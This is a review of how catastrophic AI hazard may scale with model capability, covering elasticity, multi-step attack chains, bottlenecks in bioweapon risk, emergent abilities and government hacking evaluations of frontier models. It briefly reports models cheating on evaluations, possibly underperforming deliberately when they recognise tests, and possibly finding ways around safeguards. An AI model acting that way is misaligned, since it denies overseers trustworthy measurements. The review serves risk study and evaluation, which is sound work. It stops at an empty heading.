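# Evidence on how catastrophic AI hazard scales with model capability

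## Capability, hazard and the three shapes the link could take

AI models gain abilities with each generation, and some of those abilities could help cause a catastrophe. Researchers and governments worry most about people using models to make biological weapons or attack critical computer systems, and about models taking harmful actions nobody asked for. Developers test for dangerous abilities and add protections as those abilities appear. How quickly the protections must improve depends on how the danger grows with capability. It might grow gradually, much faster than capability, or hardly at all until models overcome some last obstacle.

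Sources define "catastrophe" very differently. California's law on frontier models, the most capable ones, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a research workshop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a threshold closer to several million deaths. A model might make the smaller event much more likely while barely changing the likelihood of the larger one, so a curve that relates capability to hazard for one may not fit the other.

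### The terms

A model's capability is what it can do when used to the full. Researchers measure it by test scores, by the length of the tasks a model completes, or by an index that combines many tests. A test result is only a lower bound on capability, because the same model may do better with a different setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of memory flaw. With better software built around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

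Hazard is the expected number of catastrophes per year that a model would contribute to without safeguards. A safeguard is anything that stops a capability from turning into harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering what users send and receive, limiting who gets access, or protecting the model's files against theft. Residual risk is the hazard that gets past the safeguards, and the leak share is residual risk as a fraction of hazard.

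A car's top speed, for example, is a capability. The hazard is the number of deaths a year that cars of that speed would cause without safeguards (seat belts, speed limits and driving tests). If the safeguards prevent nine deaths in ten, the leak share is 0.1, and the deaths that still happen are the residual risk.

In this report, "hazard" means a rate, which is the usage economists of catastrophe prefer. Safety engineers often use the word for any potential source of harm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines the hazard rate as the probability of catastrophe per period. Unlike probabilities, rates add up exactly over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a rate into a probability. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or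 about 11%.

The condition "if no safeguards were in place" is hypothetical, but it is a standard assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities. Even under this assumption, hazard depends on more than the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as only the source of risk, which also depends on who wants to do harm, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves. An unchanged model can become more hazardous if more criminals take an interest in it, or less hazardous if hospitals patch their computers.

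### Smooth, steep or stepped

The useful number for comparing shapes is the elasticity, the percentage rise in hazard for each one percent rise in capability. For example, the energy of a car crash has an elasticity of two with respect to speed, because it rises with the square of speed, so a one percent increase in speed raises the energy by about two percent.

On a smooth path, the elasticity stays around one or below, so hazard grows roughly in proportion to capability or more slowly. If both could be plotted on logarithmic scales, the points would lie along a straight line with a modest slope. Each new model would add a little to a danger that people already live with, and minor incidents would become more common at about the pace that models improve.

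A steep path has an elasticity well above one. On the same plot, it would be a line that climbs several gridlines for each one it moves across, or a curve that bends upward. Each new model might then add more hazard than all the earlier ones together. There is still some warning, because sensitive enough measurements can detect the early part of the climb.

On a stepped path, hazard stays nearly flat, multiplies over a narrow range of capability, and then goes flat again. No single elasticity describes this path, and measurements from before the step give little idea of its height. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes each would-be attacker as standing on a ladder whose rungs are money, skill, materials and access, with a gate at the height where the harm becomes feasible. A model can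 supply missing rungs, but they do little for the attacker until the last one is in place and the attacker can reach the gate.

The picture also suggests why a sudden jump in the hazard from one attacker need not cause a sudden jump in total hazard. Attackers start with different levels of ability, and if they become capable of an attack at different times, the many small jumps add up to a gradual rise. A large jump in total hazard requires a great many people to lack the same capability and to get it from the same model.

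Theorists have assumed other curves to see what would follow, but have not measured them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, let the risk of extinction rise with the logarithm of consumption in one version of their model and level off at a maximum in another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a constant elasticity. Gan has hazard rise exponentially with an index of capability.

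### The choice of axis

Of the two measures that dominate discussion of AI progress, one has recently risen linearly and the other exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on dozens of tests into one score. The best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It has grown exponentially. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so at that rate 14 points a year corresponds to close to sevenfold annual growth in the time horizon.

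Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that these are the same picture with one axis transformed, and that neither axis measures capability itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have added more capability than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which is an odd result. The index has an arbitrary zero. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, on a new scale, at 150, so a "ten percent rise" in the index has no clear meaning.

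The choice of capability measure can turn a steep curve into a shallow one. Epoch's top score rose 19%, from about 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would have grown about 36-fold over the same months. If hazard rose tenfold in that period, a figure chosen only for illustration, its elasticity would be about 13 measured against the index. Measured against the time horizon, the same tenfold rise would have an elasticity of about 0.6, meaning that hazard grows more slowly than capability.

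A related illusion arises when models score near a test's maximum. If scores rise from 95% to 97% over a year in which hazard triples at a steady pace, hazard climbs gradually when plotted against time but very steeply when plotted against score, because the test barely registers further improvement.

Plotting hazard against calendar time can also make a fairly steady rise with capability look like an explosion. In Gan's scenario, which builds on judgments by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold between the first milestone and the last. Hazard per month rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because the pace of progress also increases 28-fold. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of 18 months.

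So a claim that hazard rises "steeply" is incomplete without a specified measure of capability. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that slopes and turning points in test scores likewise mean little unless the scores have natural units. True breaks are more robust, because smoothly stretching an axis can change the shape of a curve but cannot remove a break. They are hard to identify in practice, however, because there are few models to plot and a short steep stretch between two of them looks exactly like a break.

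Scoring rules can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) re-examined arithmetic problems on which larger models in the GPT-3 family seemed to acquire a skill all at once. The usual rule counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The paper rescored the same answers by how many digits would need correcting, and performance then improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that other researchers had reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

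That result does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size, and found that scores on two exams began to rise only past a certain point, even with partial credit. A later review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that finer scoring smooths some jumps and leaves others, so a sudden gain on a test deserves suspicion but may be real. Partial credit may also be the wrong standard for harm, since an attack that needs every step to work fails if any step does.

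### What it takes to hold risk flat

The shape matters because of a simple product:

residual risk = hazard × leak share

If hazard doubles, the leak share has to halve for residual risk to stay the same. More generally, if capability grows at a rate g and the elasticity is e, hazard grows at about e × g, and the leak share must fall at about the same rate. If capability doubles in a year, the leak share must therefore fall to half its previous level if the elasticity is one, and to a quarter if it is two.

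The rule gives the same answer for every capability measure, provided the elasticity e and the growth rate g come from the same measure. Multiplying an elasticity from one measure by a growth rate from another gives a meaningless result. In the invented example above, the elasticity is much larger for the index than for the time horizon and the growth rate is much smaller, but the rule requires a tenfold cut in the leak share with either measure.

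If hazard rises in a step, safeguards have to improve before the release, because there is no gradual climb during which they could catch up. When a new model multiplies hazard by k, the share of hazard that gets past safeguards must fall k-fold to keep the total that gets through from rising. For example, if safeguards stop 90% of the hazard and the next model brings a tenfold step, they must stop 99% on the day it comes out. A developer can also create a step on a smooth curve by skipping the intermediate models and releasing only the strongest.

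Economic models of catastrophe have the same structure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, which grows at rate g, and x is the share of possible consumption that a society allows itself. A lower x means more caution, so this hazard rate already includes the effect of safety policy. The factor x^β corresponds to a leak share, and it must fall at rate α × g to keep risk constant. Gan multiplies hazard by a protection factor that shrinks as safety research accumulates. In Gan's scenario, the unprotected hazard of the final model is about 57 times the proposed limit, so protection must halve it nearly six times. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

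The leak share in this product is an average over many routes to harm, and a safeguard may block only some of them. A filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, does nothing about a stolen copy of the model. The leak share may also rise as capability grows, because a more capable model could find its own way around a safeguard that contained its predecessor. In that case, the cut has to be larger than e × g.

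### Evidence without a count

There have been far too few catastrophes to find the shape of the link by counting them at each level of capability. A decade without one rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year, at 95% confidence, and the models would have changed many times during that decade. Any count would also reflect residual risk, since real models come with safeguards, and estimating hazard from it would require knowing the leak share. Murray and colleagues note that little data exists even on lesser harms that AI has caused. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the rate.

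All the evidence is therefore indirect. We have to infer success at real tasks from test scores, and then infer harm in the world from success at those tasks. Lewis argues that rough inferences are good enough for ranking models. For example, a model that scores higher on a hacking test is probably the better hacker. But the shape of a curve depends on how much better it is, and estimating that requires both inferences to be very precise.

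Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, supply the scores at the start of the chain. Experiments in which people attempt a task with and without a model provide evidence about the first link. Where researchers can't run such experiments, they ask experts for estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity specialists considered the hardest exercise that an imaginary model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would successfully build and deploy malicious software. Repeating this with harder exercises gives a curve from score to chance of success, but the curve is based on expert opinion.

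Testers pay less attention to the second link. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes capability levels that should trigger stronger safeguards, but concedes that a model could pass the hardest feasible tests and still not materially raise risk outside the laboratory. Records of real attacks and misuse are relevant to this link, as are risk models like that of Murray and colleagues, which multiply the number of attackers by their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success.

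The hazard from models acting harmfully on their own depends on whether they are disposed to do harm as well as whether they can. Barnett and Thiergart see no existing way to measure such dispositions, and warn that a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it. The most direct evidence on this kind of hazard is what models have already done without being told to, both in tests and in use.

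## Why harm can rise in a different way from test scores

Most tests score a model on one task at a time, but an attack involves many tasks in sequence, which tends to make harm rise more steeply than test scores. If models lack a single skill that an attack requires, harm can jump once they gain it. Many different people might attempt an attack, however, and the total harm across all of them can rise more smoothly.

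### Chains of steps

Suppose an attack needs 20 steps to all succeed. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%. At 95% per step it works 36% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. Going from 90% to 99% would raise the score on a test of single steps by nine percentage points, but it would raise the attack's success rate almost sevenfold. Simulated attacks on computer networks have this structure because the intruder has to make a long series of moves.

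The elasticity of success with respect to step reliability equals the number of steps, so a 1% rise in reliability raises the chance of finishing a 20-step chain by roughly 20%. Cutting the failure rate per step by a given proportion, however, multiplies the chance of success most when success is still rare. In the same chain, halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% triples the chance of success, while a further fivefold cut, to 1%, only slightly more than doubles it.

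But attackers often get more than one try, and they can do some of the steps themselves. The table shows how much both matter for the 20-step chain. It assumes that the attacker notices every failure, loses nothing by failing and has an independent chance of success on each retry, and that a person who takes over a step never fails at it.

| Reliability per step | One attempt, no help | One retry allowed per step | Ten attempts at the whole chain | A person does five of the steps |
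|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 73% | 21% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 99% | 46% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 86% |

With one retry per step, the model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time does as well as the 99% model does without retries, and further improvement adds little. Danger therefore rises less steeply with capability, because retries make weaker models more dangerous.

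The assumptions are generous, however. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so ten attempts raise the chance of success much less than the table suggests. Failure can also prevent another attempt. Someone who botches a biological attack may be arrested, whereas an intruder on a network may be able to try again the same night.

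### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave much like the simple chain. An agent would have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, so its time horizon would be a half-life. If the horizon is T, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), and doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The model fit METR's data reasonably well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

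If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that supplied the data, found that it was four to six times shorter. It also found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an early GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. Human success fell more slowly with task length than Ord's rule predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. People may be better than models at correcting errors, or the average may mix strong and weak performers.

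Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where "hazard" means the agent's rate of failure, not danger. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/T)^k). A k of one gives a constant failure rate, and a k below one means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k to be around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

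This correction greatly changes how steeply success rises as the time horizon grows. If an attack is ten times as long as a model's horizon, the model succeeds 0.1% of the time under the constant rate. After three doublings of the horizon, it succeeds 42% of the time, about 430 times as often. With k at 0.6, success rises from 6% to 45%, a sevenfold increase. The average elasticity with respect to the time horizon is about three in the first case and slightly below one in the second.

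Zhao shows that we can't tell from METR's success curve which case applies to a single task. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant failure rate, together they can produce exactly the curve that Hamilton fitted, because the longest tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Success at one particular attack could therefore follow the steep curve even though average success across many kinds of attack follows the flatter one.

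Zhao also tested whether steps stay equally hard when the task is longer. The task was a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer, and the 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 32 percentage points in a similar comparison of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If attacks behave the same way, multiplying scores from short tests will overstate a model's chance of completing the whole chain.

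When Zhao restarted the longer task at its midpoint and gave Qwen3-8B the correct value, the error rate fell back to the level of the short task. A person who can check intermediate results might therefore help more than the five steps in the table suggest, because each check splits one long chain into two short ones. But this evidence is limited to two small models doing arithmetic, and many attacks offer no easy way to check the work so far.

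### Bottlenecks

The calculations so far gave every step the same reliability. Suppose instead that a model performs 19 steps with 99% reliability and the last one with 1%. The attack then works about 0.8% of the time. Making the first 19 steps perfect would raise that only to 1%, but improving just the last step to 50% would raise it to 41%. A developer who tracked the average score over all 20 steps would see it rise by less than three points while the attack became fifty times as likely to succeed.

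A bottleneck makes hazard jump suddenly only if models gain the missing skill all at once. If their reliability at the last step rises gradually from 1% to 50% over several generations, hazard rises gradually too. In practice, it is hard to know which skill is the bottleneck. Hands-on laboratory skill is often proposed as the bottleneck in biology, but *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes that it is much of a barrier.

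In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2025) looked for a bottleneck in what models can reveal about new chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. His test case was mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. A group of scientists had concluded that such cells could be catastrophic, and Esvelt ran the study before they published their report in December 2024. The conclusion was therefore not in any model's training data, and Esvelt could grade the models' answers against the report.

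Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. None of them knew of the report on the subject. Ten used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. The ten who used Sonnet averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the other two averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article scored 36 on the same scheme. Sonnet's answers had often included the claim that the bacteria could not grow, and its users largely accepted it.

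Then Esvelt, one of the report's authors, questioned Sonnet for 15 minutes while trying not to give it any hints. Esvelt asked for examples and told the model to reconsider, whether or not its answers were right. Sonnet's summary of that conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, questioned the same way, scored 5.

Esvelt infers four stages. In the first, a model cannot reason about the threat even with guidance from an expert who already knows of it. In the second, it can reason about the threat, but only with that guidance. In the third, it can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know of it, and in the fourth, to anyone. Moving from the first stage to the second adds little hazard, because it helps only people who already know of the threat. The later moves could add much more, because each greatly increases the number of people who could learn of it.

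The evidence for the stages is thin. Two people make a very weak comparison group, and the study covers a single threat. Esvelt cannot be sure that both models received equal help, and no model in the study reached the third or fourth stage. Results from only two models also cannot distinguish a step from a steep slope. Esvelt expects the stages to be points on a gradient and thinks a new model might skip from the first to the third. The second stage would then not provide the early warning Esvelt hopes for.

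### Adding up attackers and targets

Hazard includes catastrophes from everyone who might cause them, and people differ in skill, money and equipment. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a simple model of this for biological attacks. In the model, an attacker must pass several independent steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and a few very strong ones.

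In the model, an attack that does occur probably comes from a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. In an invented example, a weak actor passes each step half the time and a strong one passes each step 95% of the time. The weak actor completes a ten-step attack about 0.1% of the time, and the strong one 60% of the time, so weak actors would have to outnumber strong ones by about 600 to one to pose an equal danger. If the attack needs only three steps, a ratio of seven to one is enough. Sandberg and Nelson find that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack as the number of steps falls. A tool that takes over whole steps might therefore add more hazard than one that makes each step slightly more reliable.

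Adding up attackers also smooths the curve, because their individual jumps come at different times. Suppose that only people above some bar of skill and resources can carry out an attack, and that better models gradually lower the bar. If skill and resources follow a power law, each one percent drop in the bar raises the number of people above it by a fixed percentage, which depends on how quickly numbers thin out towards the top. If halving the bar doubles the number of people above it, hazard doubles too. If halving it multiplies the number by eight, the curve is just as smooth but much steeper.

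Differences among targets also make harm rise more smoothly as capability grows. Hospitals and power companies defend their computers to different standards, so a slightly better hacking tool lets attackers into slightly more of them. This smoothing fails when many targets run the same software, because one newly found flaw could expose all of them on the same day.

AI could make many people capable of an attack at once if most of them lack the same thing and AI supplies it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how many people could engineer a virus by adding estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with the necessary resources. The total is 89,000 today and 981,000 if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The yearly chance of an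 epidemic started by a lone attacker rises by a smaller factor, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti expects the newly capable groups to attempt attacks at a lower rate than the biologists. These figures are judgments about two situations, with and without the coaching, so they don't show whether hazard would rise gradually or jump between them.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological catastrophe has one such step, which is finding out whether a newly designed organism will actually spread in the outside world. Montague puts this at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and holds that AI cannot remove it because what is missing is data from the environment, not intelligence.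 If so, better models would barely raise the hazard from individuals and small groups, however well they scored on biology tests. (Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as locating most of the danger in weak actors, which is close to the reverse of their main result.)

Montague offers no measurements for those multiples, and the argument covers only novel organisms. Known pathogens already spread, though Montague thinks they would do less damage because doctors understand them. So the bottleneck may apply to the very largest catastrophes but not to an outbreak that kills thousands, in which case the two hazards would rise differently as models become more capable.

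### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already had a similar argument about sudden changes in test scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and if it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that pass-or-fail scoring had created most of the jumps.

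Their explanation applies the chain calculation to another setting. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability x, it gets all n digits right with probability x^n. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out, a few widely spaced points on such a curve look like a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing the scoring rule.

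Later work has narrowed the claim but not overturned it. The turning points in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* still appeared under finer scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that changing the scoring rule removed the jump on only three tasks in one family of models, and that the criteria behind the broader survey of tasks are open to debate. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

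The argument that sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored is much less reassuring for catastrophic harm. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that Schaeffer and colleagues never called pass-or-fail measures wrong, only less predictable than continuous ones. An examiner can choose to give credit for 19 correct digits out of 20 on an arithmetic test, but an attack in which every step is necessary fails if any step fails. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds with probability x, the whole attack succeeds with probability x^20, so the smoother per-step score is a misleading measure of the danger.

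Part of the explanation for test scores also applies to harm, because the definition of a catastrophe is also a scoring rule. If the damage from a typical AI-assisted attack grew steadily from $100 million to $2 billion, a count of attacks above California's $1 billion line would stay near zero and then rise sharply. A record of damage in dollars would show the trend much earlier. Similarly, if a model's reliability at each step of an attack improves smoothly, testers who know the steps can calculate roughly when the whole chain will start to work, before any model has completed it. A bottleneck at a step they had not thought to test would still make their estimate wrong.

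## Tests of hacking ability

Hacking ability is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Several groups have tracked it over many generations of models and agree that it is growing fast. In 2026 they recorded some large jumps, which could leave no time to improve safeguards.

### Estimating a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon for software tasks, and other researchers have since applied it to hacking. They collect tasks of very different lengths and time skilled people doing them. Then they run a model on every task and fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A simple form of the curve is

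p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply p falls as t increases. The 80% horizon is T / 4^(1/b), which is T/4 if b = 1 and T/2 if b = 2. The researchers get a doubling time by fitting an exponential to the horizons of the leading models against their release dates.

The longest-running government series comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses the stricter 80% criterion. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable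 over time. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

Models sometimes cheat on such tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff read the records of each published evaluation and know of no successful cheating in the results.

### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year, for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

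In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. It is hard to tell how far above, because the test was nearly too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. When a model keeps succeeding on even the longest tasks, the data can't show at what task length its success rate would drop to 80%. AISI also has human timings for only a few of those six tasks.

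Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found 50% horizons doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

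These numbers are better evidence of the rate of growth than of the level. In June 2025, Peters found a similar doubling time of about five months in a forerunner of the Lyptus study, but put the best models' horizon at only six minutes. At the Lyptus rate, six minutes would have grown to about 16 by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, not to the three hours in the Lyptus study. Most of the difference must come from changes in method. The earlier study gave models one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times, and took all its longer tasks from hacking competitions.

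Time horizons on software tasks have grown at much the same pace. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

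| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success criterion | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
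| METR data, AISI's calculation | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

The estimates for recent years all fall between four and six months, apart from AISI's first. The estimates are not independent, since they cover many of the same models. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough to test new models, and it noted in January 2026 that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks.

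### How much the token budget matters

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens limits models' performance, especially that of the newest ones. AISI observed in early 2026 that older models gained little from a larger budget because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Recent models keep improving as the budget grows. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months of progress.

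AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens.

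The horizon at the frontier rose from about two hours to about 14 when models were given 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. (The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task is still 12 hours.) The trend for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the larger budget steepened the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate by the same amount, the doubling time would be about three months. The measured rate of progress in hacking therefore depends partly on the token budget.

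The larger token budget is the better guide to hazard, because a serious attacker could easily afford more than the smaller one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI built two simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test models on whole chains of steps. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network with about 20 machines, and a full attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial system, and a full attack on it has seven steps.

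AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full completion of the corporate attack "The Last Ones", in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. It could not finish "Cooling Tower", where it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network before reaching the industrial part. Within weeks, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" six times in ten and "Cooling Tower" three times in ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" three times in ten.

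The average number of steps completed suggests a less abrupt change than a first completion does. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) compares it with the best American models at the time. The last column of the table, calculated from the average, shows how often a model would finish if all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt.

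| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | Expected with equally hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Best American models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

Completions increase fairly steadily with the average, so the first one seems to be part of a gradual rise. All the models finish less often than the simple chain predicts, which suggests that the later steps are harder than the early ones. But each model had only ten attempts, so the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be luck.

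Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. No model finished the corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have shown no completions. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million limit.

The ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. The attacker starts with access, and the designers have built in a path to the goal. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. These differences could affect how steeply success rises with capability, as well as how often attacks succeed, because retries make the rise less steep and defenders who react to the first mistake would prevent them.

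### How soon open-weight models follow

Developers can restrict the use of Mythos Preview, but not of a model whose files anyone can download. The time open-weight models take to match a restricted model is therefore the time defenders have to prepare for attackers who face no safeguards. Lyptus estimated this delay at 5.7 months. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

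AISI's estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It matched the four-month-older Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only the nearly seven-month-older Opus 4.5 on the corporate network. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months leaves the best open-weight models with a third to a half of the frontier's horizon.

AI agents can already do a good deal of hacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge from an earlier RAND study of human participants, each in under an hour and with little guidance.

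It's less clear that open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the jumps of April 2026. Kimi K3, which was due for open-weight release in late July, completed the network attack once. But it produced no complete exploits on a test where the best models averaged 20 out of 41, according to CAISI.

### Mythos Preview's exploits

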